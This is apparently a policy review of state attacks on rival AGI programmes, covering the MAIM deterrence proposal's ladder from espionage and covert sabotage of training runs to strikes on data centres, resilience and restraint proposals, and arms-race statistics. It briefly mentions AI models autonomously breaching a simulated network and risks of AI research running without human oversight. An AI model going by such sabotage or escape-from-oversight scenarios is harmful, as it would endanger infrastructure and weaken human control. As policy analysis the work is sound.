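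The executive summary recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might act to keep China from getting AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China gets there first. In the full report, Stokes lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures. He says military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system should be among the options, including preventive strikes before China has finished developing it. At a public event the following week, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

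Stokes's report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French news article. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his warning that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries. The press headlines accurately described the option but gave little sense of how dangerous Stokes considered it.

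Several of his other conclusions weaken the case for an attack. He finds that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If that takes time, the United States could respond after China built AGI instead of bombing beforehand. He also finds that China's approach to AGI has mixed aims. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but Chinese researchers do not organise their work around it as Silicon Valley does. If the United States attacked on suspicion, it could therefore hit a country that was mainly trying to put AI into its factories, much as it invaded Iraq over a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

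The exercise still has some merit, because officials who worked through a strike on paper might learn before a crisis how little it would achieve. But Chinese officials can read the proposal too. It gives them evidence of how Americans would behave if China pulled ahead, and a reason to hide their progress and spread out their computers.

The Chinese press reported the proposal within days. Guancha, a nationalist news site, headlined its story *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, which opens with the words "reckless in the extreme". Guancha said the proposal uses a technology that does not yet exist as an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure, and pushes technological competition towards actual war. The military channel of China.com carried the same story. The phrase in the headline seems to come from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who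 had said that striking Chinese data centres because of how China might use them later "would be the height of recklessness".

The diplomatic damage was limited. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September as planned and agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Chinese officials know that a think tank's report is very different from a government's war plan. The exercise would be much harder to ignore if the Pentagon announced it.

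### Which states could attack

| Attacker | What it could use | Main reason to attack | Main reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Cyberattacks, tampered components, sabotage, long-range missiles, a blockade of Taiwan | To stop an American monopoly | American nuclear and conventional retaliation |
| Russia | Cyberattacks, sabotage, submarine-launched missiles | To protect its nuclear deterrent | The same retaliation, and China would gain most |
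| A middle power such as Iran | Drones and missiles against nearby sites, cyberattacks | To punish an enemy during a war | It cannot reach most frontier AI and has no nuclear weapons |
| United States | Cyberattacks, theft, stealth bombers, cruise missiles | To keep a monopoly, or stop a Chinese one | Chinese nuclear retaliation |

China's best options against the American mainland are covert. A long-range missile with a conventional warhead looks much like a nuclear one on radar, and an American president would have minutes to decide which it was. Sabotage would be slower but less likely to cause a nuclear war. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise. A faulty batch of power equipment could delay a project, and the owner might take months to work out whether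 anyone had tampered with the equipment.

Drones have also made open sabotage easier. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases thousands of kilometres from the front with more than a hundred drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. China could carry out a similar attack on American data centres. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia and did not care if Russia knew who was responsible. China would need to be able to deny responsibility, but few other countries would have both the means and the motive.

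Russia has less to gain, because China would benefit most if an American project failed. It would have a serious motive only if it thought American AI was about to expose its submarines and missile launchers. Katzke and Futerman note that Russian military planners have recently discussed limited nuclear strikes, which is worrying in a state that might feel it had few other options.

Middle powers can attack frontier AI only where it is within their reach, as it is for Iran in the Gulf. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard threatened to hit the Stargate UAE data centre if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. Iran made the threat mainly to protect the grid, in a war that was not about AI. Most middle powers that AI displaces are American allies or trading partners, and an attack would harm them far more than AI has. South Korea could hurt American AI much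 more by withholding memory chips than by any military means.

The United States has the widest choice of weapons. American stealth bombers hit Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but China's air defences are far stronger than Iran's. Huawei's site at Horinger is also only about 400 kilometres from Beijing, and bombers heading towards the capital could make Chinese leaders think the attack was aimed at them or their nuclear forces. Stokes would also consider stealing Chinese AGI, which carries much less risk of war. He admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technology.

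The United States therefore has both the best means of attack and the motive that RAND considers more dangerous. China is in a weaker position but has the fear that most writers worry about. It is far from obvious that China poses the greater risk because it has fallen behind.

### What an attack could not destroy

A strike on a data centre destroys chips, cooling equipment and power supplies, but the model survives if someone has kept a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The researchers would remember how they trained it, and rivals may already know much of the method from published papers and former employees.

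The effect of an attack therefore depends heavily on its timing. Losing the main site before training is complete could set the project back by months, though engineers regularly save copies of a half-trained model. After training, the owner could run the finished model in any large data centre that survived. The owner would still have AGI but could run fewer copies of it, which matters if its military value lies in running millions of them.

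An attacker could target people instead, as Israel did in June 2025 when it killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists. But the leading AI laboratories employ thousands of people, many of whom could do one another's jobs, and killing them in San Francisco or Hangzhou would enrage the public more than destroying a building would.

Dispersed hardware is a similar problem. Horinger is one of China's largest computing sites, but by Epoch AI's figures it holds only a few per cent of the country's computing power. An American campaign to set back Chinese AI would have to hit dozens of places, some in cities and many also serving hospitals and banks. If China expected an attack, it could move chips into tunnels or ordinary office buildings. Training runs are slower when split between sites, but engineers are getting better at splitting them.

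The strikes in the Gulf and Russia did damage that takes months to repair. China could not expect one attack on a few American sites to delay the American programme that long, because companies could shift their most important work to other sites. Even a seven-month delay across the whole programme would only bring the two countries level.

The United States would face the same difficulty if it attacked to keep a monopoly. China would start rebuilding at once, knowing that AGI was possible and having strong political reasons to hurry. The United States would have to bomb China, a nuclear power, repeatedly to remain the only country with AGI for ten years.

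## Proposals to prevent an attack: threats of sabotage, resilience and restraint

A state that cannot destroy a rival's AI programme may still be able to slow it down, and threatening to do so might persuade the rival not to race. The proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on this kind of deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named it after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

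### How MAIM would work

In the scheme that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, each great power threatens to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligence. A state first spies on the project to find out how far it has got. It then turns to covert sabotage, using an insider or a hacker to corrupt the training process so that the finished model performs badly. If that fails, it can openly use cyberattacks to shut down a data centre's cooling or power. The next step is missile strikes, though they think these will probably be unnecessary. The most extreme step is to threaten assets unrelated to AI.

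Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as both a forecast and a recommendation. Other states have reason to interfere with a rival's superintelligence project, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. These states also have spies and hackers who can already reach the AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect sabotage whether or not anyone takes their advice. They want to make it more predictable through agreed limits, inspections, data centres far from cities, and switches that would let several states halt a project together.

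So far, little public evidence supports the forecast. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to smarter-than-human AI, David Abecassis tests the scheme against the standard theory of deterrence and asks why governments have not already gone beyond export controls. One possible answer, from Karl Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues, is that Chinese leaders may be content to stay close behind the Americans and make better use of the technology, in which case they gain more by stealing American AI than by wrecking it.

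Delaney guesses there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together these make a 25% chance that MAIM works. The same figures imply a 17% chance of a dangerous confrontation, in which China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down.

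### Seeing a dangerous project

States have no way to monitor AI that compares to the satellites that detect a missile launch almost at once. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this the main objection to MAIM. Satellite images can show roughly how many chips a data centre holds, but not whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a better model.

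Even a spy inside an AI developer might not know what its models will be able to do. Abecassis points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and that a finished model can gain new abilities when engineers give it better tools. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that rivals would watch each other almost to the point of paranoia, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

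Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence would be hard to observe, with or without MAIM. They add that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-funded state to learn a great deal, and that the threat of sabotage would help it demand inspections. MIRI finds this last point circular, because a state would need a believable threat to get inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten another target, such as the rival's power grid, but the rival would see that as blackmail.

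Delaney notes that anyone who favours MAIM should not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals would then see less and might turn to missiles. But a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can get into is probably also open to other governments and some criminals.

### Agreeing where the line lies

The clearest limit that the MAIM papers propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research with no human help. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can approach this limit in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

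Suppose AI does part of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research runs ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work, and a hundred times as fast when it does 99%. Neither case is full automation, so neither crosses the line. But a laboratory that kept up the higher speed for a month would complete about eight years of ordinary research. Beijing could not tell which speed a laboratory had reached from a spy's report that AI was doing "nearly all" of the work.

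Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no country has tested the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because a government that shuts down the American power grid knows what it has done and is unsure only of the response, while an AI company that automates a little more of its research each month may not know that it has done anything a foreign government would fight over.

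Abecassis would move the line earlier, to a stage such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Chip factories and data centres are much easier to monitor than research methods. But an earlier line would give up much of the benefit of advanced AI, and the United States and China have already built many data centres that it would presumably forbid.

### Stopping it in time

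Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for a rival to identify it and respond.

Even a timely attack may achieve little. Engineers track training closely and can return to the last good copy of a model. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and a company that found a similar worm in its data centre could turn off the power before it spread. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, sabotage by both sides slowed both programmes and stopped neither. Missile strikes may be no more effective. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

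Delaney writes that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could set AI back by years, because the electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across the country. This method is the most likely to work but also the most dangerous, because no president would see it as a limited warning.

If sabotage only causes delay, it may not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it has little reason to give in. Suppose an American project costs $500 billion and its backers value success at $20 trillion. Even if Chinese sabotage cut the chance of success to 5%, the project's expected value would be $1 trillion, twice its cost. Sabotage would have to push the chance below 2.5% for the expected value to fall below the cost. Abecassis adds that governments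 often dislike risk more than this calculation allows for, so a high chance of losing the whole investment might still deter them.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that races anyway. They argue that protecting the project takes money and time away from research, and that a state reveals its intentions to rivals if it refuses inspections and ignores early sabotage. These effects are plausible, but they fall short of preventing superintelligence, and by the time rivals got this warning, both sides would already be attacking each other's computers.

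### Keeping the fight limited

Nuclear weapons deter sabotage as well as invasion. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expect that, they have no reason to take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously.

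Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require retaliation, or even a known culprit, because sabotage makes a project fail no matter who carried it out. But they also want states to use small early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which a state cannot do anonymously. If the cooling fails at a data centre in Texas and nobody claims responsibility, the US government may suspect China, Russia or an equipment fault. If China claims responsibility, the warning is clear, but the American president also comes under political pressure to retaliate.

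They also expect most governments to come to regard a bid for dominance through AI as an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. Attitudes to nuclear deterrence changed as much after 1945. It would be dangerous if only Beijing had accepted the new rule, because it would then expect Washington to see its sabotage as self-defence, and could be badly wrong.

Russia fits the scheme worst. It has no frontier AI programme, so it could not offer to slow down in return for an American slowdown, as China could. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

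### What AI hackers change

The UK AI Security Institute has reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help. This suggests that the lower steps of the MAIM ladder are becoming easier to carry out. However, nobody was defending the network, so the result does not prove that the models could get into a well-guarded laboratory.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects a leap in cyberattack to bring a leap in defence too, with an unclear net effect between countries with equally good AI. But the United States has better AI than China, so an American laboratory can use its newest model to find and fix the holes in its own network months before China has a model that could exploit them. As the gap widens, MAIM would stop being mutual, because sabotaging the other country's projects would become easier for American hackers and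 harder for Chinese ones.

China would also have a reason to act early, because a way into an American data centre that works today might stop working within months. Open-weight models trail the most advanced models by a few months, so other countries would soon have similar tools. Investigators would then have more suspects, and Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to imitate another country's coding style well enough to mislead investigators. A third country that wanted the United States and China to fight could sabotage one of them and make the other look responsible.

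### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller, one of MAIM's early critics, lists three ways to influence a potential attacker's decision: making an attack likely to fail, making it too damaging to the attacker, or making peace more attractive.

Air defences, decoys, better computer security and spare capacity can make an attack on an AI programme likely to fail. Most of these measures threaten nobody, but the programme's owner has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is still unprotected. Cheap attacks are especially hard to discourage. If a cyberattack costs $10 million and success would be worth $10 billion, it is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 0.1%, unless the attacker fears punishment.

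A threat of retaliation has to deter a state that may think it is already losing. Mueller says such a state might gladly give up a less valuable asset to destroy a more valuable one of its opponent's, so a promise to destroy one Chinese data centre for every American one would not be enough. A threat of heavier retaliation is harder to believe, particularly when the attack was small and its source uncertain. Putting possible targets near civilians could make retaliation more believable, because civilian deaths would demand a response. The MAIM proposal calls for data centres in remote places to avoid that pressure to retaliate.

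Reassurance would solve the problem completely if it convinced Beijing that American leadership in AI was harmless, but Mueller calls that an ambitious aspiration at present. Governments that already distrust the United States will find confirmation in what it says and does, and will believe its actions over its words when the two conflict. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, as with a supply of chips that could be cut off.

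The three approaches also conflict with one another. A data centre cannot be both well protected and deliberately vulnerable to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may calm China while making it more capable of attacking. Mueller therefore favours steps that do little to undermine the other approaches, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace an attack. He also advises the United States not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. AI companies have a strong incentive to ignore that advice, because large promises attract investors.

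### Surviving an attack

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the defensive approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for an adversary whose AI-enabled forces change quickly. The aim is to avoid disaster whoever is ahead and to keep as many options as possible for later, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a country can "ride out" a first strike if enough of its weapons survive to retaliate.

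Resilience can deter an attack by lowering its chance of success, even if some chance remains. In the earlier example of a declining state, war was worthwhile only if an attack had a better than two-in-three chance of preventing the shift in power, so back-up sites that lowered the chance to a half would be enough to deter one. But back-up sites take time to build. If China had an 80% chance of success this year and expected a 50% chance in two years, it would have a reason to attack this year.

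Hendrycks and Khoja think that a secretive and heavily protected AI race would cause panic. That depends on what Chinese leaders believe. They have no reason to be alarmed by extra American data centres if they regard AI as a long economic contest. But if they think an American superintelligence would end China's independence, each protected site takes away a way to stop it without going to war.

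Mazarr takes the first view of AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. He therefore proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate on shared dangers such as terrorists with biological weapons. Each would keep watching the other, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related attacks and accidents.

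A government could break the promise nearly as easily as it made it, since embarrassment would not stop one that had decided to bomb Texas. Mazarr admits that pledges alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other so little. The proposal also requires them to stay level with each other, while American export controls are meant to hold China back. If AI research suddenly sped up, Mazarr's main reason for expecting calm would no longer apply. He thinks resilience would soften the shock, but Washington would have to build much of it before knowing whether it was needed.

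### Showing that a leader would hold back

None of this addresses other countries' fear that the United States will dominate them once it can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince them that it won't. They define "trampling" as using an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten another state's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to do so even when it would be easy.

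A rival's fear depends on whether AI can give anyone such an advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would then abuse it. Restraint changes only the last. Suppose a government would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of being trampled:

| What the rival believes | Unsure about AI | Certain about AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI can give a decisive advantage | 50% | 100% |
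| The United States will get it | 60% | 100% |
| The United States would abuse it | 40% | 40% |
| Overall chance of being trampled | 12% | 40% |
| The same, if restraint halves the fear of abuse | 6% | 20% |

A moderately convincing promise is enough to prevent the attack in the first column, but not in the second. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably fail in the most demanding case, but they doubt that any government will be so certain. Also, a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs to trust the promise only until then.

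The usual way to make a promise believable is to penalize breaking it. AI weakens this method because the gain from breaking the promise is so large. If the US government pledged to forfeit $1 trillion, about 3% of today's American economy, and AI then made that economy ten times bigger, the forfeit would be only 0.3% of it. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Even a president who sincerely intends to hold back in 2027 may change their mind once no one can resist the United States, or may be succeeded in 2029 by someone with different intentions.

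Patell and Guest are therefore interested in "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very difficult to trample on other countries instead of merely discouraging it. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that tell an AI model how to behave. Delaney describes a strong version, in which a model refuses to help overthrow a foreign government and blocks attempts to build a successor without the same rule. The Pentagon would strongly oppose this, and China would still need some way to check which model the Pentagon was running.

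Patell and Guest defend making concessions to adversaries of the United States by arguing that avoiding a war with China benefits Americans. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win. Promises by the government might also have to cover private companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the win as a sign of American state power, though the laboratory is based in London.

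*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the related point that a country's own conduct affects whether its rivals race. By cutting off even its closest allies in June, the United States has made it harder to convince Beijing that it would use superintelligence with restraint.

### What middle powers could do

MAIM and Mazarr's plan both require someone to find out what each side is building, but neither Washington nor Beijing wants the other's engineers in its laboratories. They might accept inspectors from Singapore or Switzerland more readily, though both would still worry about leaks. If the line were drawn at chip production, as Abecassis proposes, middle powers would matter more. ASML knows where it has delivered its machines, and SK Hynix and Samsung know how much high-bandwidth memory they sell, so the Dutch and South Korean governments could help detect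 a secret build-up without entering any data centres.

Mueller counts redundancy among allies as part of resilience, so allies could also host spare American computing capacity. A copy of a model in Norway or Canada would survive the loss of every site in Virginia. But the host would face the danger of attack that Gulf states have already experienced. Before agreeing, it should ask whether the United States would treat an attack on the data center as an attack on itself.

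Middle powers are in a weaker position as guarantors. Mueller suggests that even an international AI project that excluded China might reassure it, if American allies seemed able to moderate how the United States used the results. The proposal to give allies an off switch for American data centres would provide that ability, if the United States ever agreed to it. Without such a switch or something similar, China has little reason to think that Japan or Australia could restrain an American president. India, which is not a treaty ally, might be a more convincing guarantor, but it has its own border dispute with China.

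Some middle powers may share China's fears. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even allies would be gravely concerned if a state let AI design its own successors with little human oversight, because a loss of control would endanger them too. Allies are unlikely to sabotage an American laboratory over this, and their best protection may be power grids, hospitals and banks that can keep working during an AI-related attack or failure. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could let countries that don't reach advanced AI first overtake the leaders later.

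Restraint, as Patell and Guest define it, would protect a country's survival but not its income. The United States could fully keep a promise of restraint while American AI companies took over the Philippines' call-centre business.

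## Statistical studies of arms races, power shifts and economic shocks

Deterrence, resilience and restraint would have to work on governments that see a rival arming or pulling ahead. Political scientists have collected data on how governments in that position acted over the past two centuries, and economists have studied what happens when citizens lose work or income. None of the cases involves AI, and most of the wars happened before nuclear weapons existed.

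### Arms races and escalation

Michael Wallace started the modern debate in 1979 with *Arms Races and Escalation*, which examined which of 99 serious disputes between major powers became wars. He fitted a curve to each state's military spending before the dispute, used it to estimate how fast spending was growing, and multiplied the two states' growth rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race and 3 of the 71 others.

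Critics soon pointed out that a product of 100 can come from two states that each raise spending by 10% a year, but also from one that raises it by 50% and another by 2%, which hardly counts as an arms race. They also objected that Wallace split large wars into pairs of states, so a single war could supply several cases. The war of 1914, in which Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Britain, France and Russia, could supply up to six.

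Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's scores, and in 1983 he recoded the disputes. He counted an arms race only if both states had raised military spending by an average of at least 8% a year over the previous three years, and he stopped counting the world wars many times. With these changes, most of the effect Wallace had found disappeared.

Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing the rival definitions of an arms race on the rival lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation was positive and statistically significant whichever definition and list she used, and it changed little when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars. Her figures below use Diehl's definition and a longer list of disputes between major powers.

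| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since about a quarter of disputes after an arms race became wars in both studies. But Diehl had only 13 such disputes. Even if arms races had no effect, a gap as wide as the one he found between disputes with and without an arms race would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Sample had 53 disputes that followed an arms race, and 14 became wars. If arms races had no effect, the expected number would be about 6, and a result of 14 would occur by chance about three times in ten thousand. Diehl showed that Wallace's 82% was far too high, but he had too few cases to show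 that arms races are harmless.

Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states show a similar difference. Of those that followed a mutual military build-up, 21% became wars with at least a thousand deaths, compared with 8% of the rest.

All these comparisons include only disputes, so they leave out any arms race that prevented a dispute. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals arm and another 100 don't. The first group has 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars, and the second has 50, of which 5 become wars. Disputes are then three times as likely to escalate after an arms race (30% against 10%), yet the pairs that armed fought fewer wars (3 against 5).

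Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without regard to whether a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals. This is evidence against the old advice to prepare for war if you want peace, at least for conventional weapons.

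### Why the link may not be a cause

Two governments that expect to fight each other will buy weapons first, so an arms race can precede a war without influencing the decision to fight. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to work out whether arms races lead to war directly, indirectly or not at all.

Gibler and colleagues tried to deal with this by modelling what brings rivals into a dispute separately from what turns the dispute into a war, and they still found the link. But a model can adjust only for hostility that researchers can measure. Nioutsikos, who studies Greece and Turkey, thinks work on some rivalries has stalled because nobody can measure motives well.

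Motives matter a great deal for AI because companies pay for most of it, and they do so to win customers. If arms races come before wars mainly because hostile states arm, a boom in data centres is a weaker warning than an equally fast naval build-up. Who paid for the chips, and why, matters less if rivals go to war because the weapons themselves frighten them. Katzke and Futerman cite Gibler and colleagues when they state that arms races can cause conflict, then draw an analogy with superintelligence. The cited study covered conventional arms and found an association rather than a causal effect, so it supports the analogy only weakly.

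It is unclear whether the United States and China are in an arms race by these definitions. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year in 2023, 2024 and 2025, just below Diehl's threshold. The capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, or grows by roughly 150% a year. A researcher would find no arms race using the defence budget but an extremely fast one using chip capacity, and would have no past cases to show which measure matters.

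Nuclear weapons are a further reason not to apply Sample's 26% to a Chinese–American dispute over AI. In later work she found the link between build-ups and war mainly in disputes before 1945. Fear of nuclear retaliation probably weakened the link after that, and the same fear would be present in a crisis over AI unless AI had made retaliation avoidable.

### Allison's sixteen rising powers

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, produced the most quoted figure on power shifts. His *Destined for War* (2017) lists 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising state threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunited Germany since 1990.

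The 75% figure depends on what counts as a case. Joseph Nye, another Harvard political scientist, objected in *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017) that Britain let Prussia build a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century and did not fight Germany until 1914. Allison could have counted that as two cases, one of them peaceful. If critics found eight peaceful shifts that he left out, the share ending in war would fall to 50%.

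Allison also has no comparison group. Testing whether power shifts cause wars requires knowing how often great powers fought when the balance of power was steady, and in earlier centuries they fought often. The wars on his list do not all have the same cause. In 1941 Japan, which he lists as the rising state, attacked the United States, so that war did not begin with a ruling power striking before it lost its lead.

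Only two of the 16 cases fall entirely in the period since 1945, and both were peaceful. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if each had carried a 50% risk of war, there would have been a one-in-four chance that both stayed peaceful.

In the bargaining model in *Unfair Fights*, a study of preventive conflict and new nuclear programmes, preventive conflict is more likely when the state that fears decline starts out much stronger than its rival, in part because it can be surer of the outcome. Shifts in which a rising state catches up with and then overtakes its rival, which are Allison's main concern, are not especially dangerous in the model. On this view, the United States would be more likely to attack a hostile middle power with an advanced AI project than to attack China.

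### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to an attack on AI, because they aim to stop a technology rather than defeat an army. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted a case as serious consideration if leaders authorised force without using it, a government asked another to help with an attack, or a leader or cabinet member argued for an attack in private. Kreps, a political scientist, has since argued for reaching AGI quickly.

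Three conditions made an attack or a serious plan for one more likely: the two states had already fought each other, the target was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged. The estimate for earlier violence was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Earlier violence therefore very probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the code in 2020 and got the same result as Fuhrmann and Kreps, which rules out an arithmetic error but doesn't test the choice of cases.

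China meets all three conditions as a possible target of the United States. It is autocratic, its interests differ from those of the United States, and the two armies fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The United States meets only two as a possible target of China, because it is not autocratic. This fits RAND's view that the leading state may be the more likely attacker, though RAND's reasoning is different.

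Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and that concern about international condemnation did not appear to matter. But Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several governments that considered an attack and then held back, often partly because of the consequences they expected.

| Who considered an attack | Target | When | What stood in the way |
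|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Officials thought the military cost was too high |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Washington did not agree to help |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Fear of international condemnation, among other things |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | The likely military cost, and then a diplomatic deal |

The likely explanation is that the statistical study counts attacks and plans for attacks together. A government that fears retaliation may still draw up plans, and the fear may affect only whether it carries them out. The retaliation in the data was also non-nuclear, since none of the targets had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann lists a few plans against states that did have them, including a Soviet plan to strike Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but no great power carried one out. Iraq, already at war, fired missiles at Israel's Dimona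 reactor in 1991 and missed.

### A forecast about Iran

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps used their findings to judge that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied. They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel had already fought several wars against each country. It had never fought Iran directly, and Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, some perhaps secret.

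The forecast held for thirteen years, until Israel and the United States bombed the Iranian programme in June 2025. They attacked Iran on a larger scale in February 2026. The condition that Fuhrmann and Kreps had stressed most no longer applied by the time of the first attack, because Israel and Iran had struck each other's territory in 2024. Iran had dispersed its facilities, but this did not prevent the attacks.

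*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) examines why Iran's ability to quickly build a nuclear bomb did not protect it from attack. In theory, a state close to having a bomb can deter an attack by threatening to build one. Fuhrmann had proposed three conditions for this to work: the state can make the nuclear material, it has a great deal at stake, and it is not clearly building a weapon. Iran arguably met all three. In 2024, Iranian officials openly threatened to build a bomb if Israel took certain actions, then largely stopped, apparently because they concluded that the threats made an attack more likely.

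The article attributes the 2025 attack on Iran to a combination of conventional weakness and a nuclear programme that was advanced enough to worry Iran's enemies but still vulnerable to attack. Israel had badly damaged Iran's allies, air defences and missile forces before June 2025. It also had good intelligence, so it could expect to know if Iran started to assemble a weapon. American policy also mattered. Washington urged Israel not to hit nuclear sites in October 2024, and Israel held off, but the Trump administration was willing to approve an attack the following year. Statistical studies of pairs of states can easily miss this kind of influence from a third government.

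China does not share Iran's conventional military weakness, so Iran's experience is a more direct warning to a middle power that tries to build frontier AI against American wishes. Announcing that it could finish quickly would probably make such a state less safe. It would be safer with a finished system, or with none, than if it were visibly close to finishing one.

In a later version of their model, Bas and Coe assume that a state can see its rival's nuclear progress only imperfectly. This produces false alarms and some mistaken wars, and they report that, contrary to earlier studies, the historical evidence fits the model. Iran's enemies could measure its uranium enrichment, but there is no comparable measure of how close a state is to AGI. Iran had enriched some uranium to 60% and could have made enough weapons-grade material for a first bomb within weeks.

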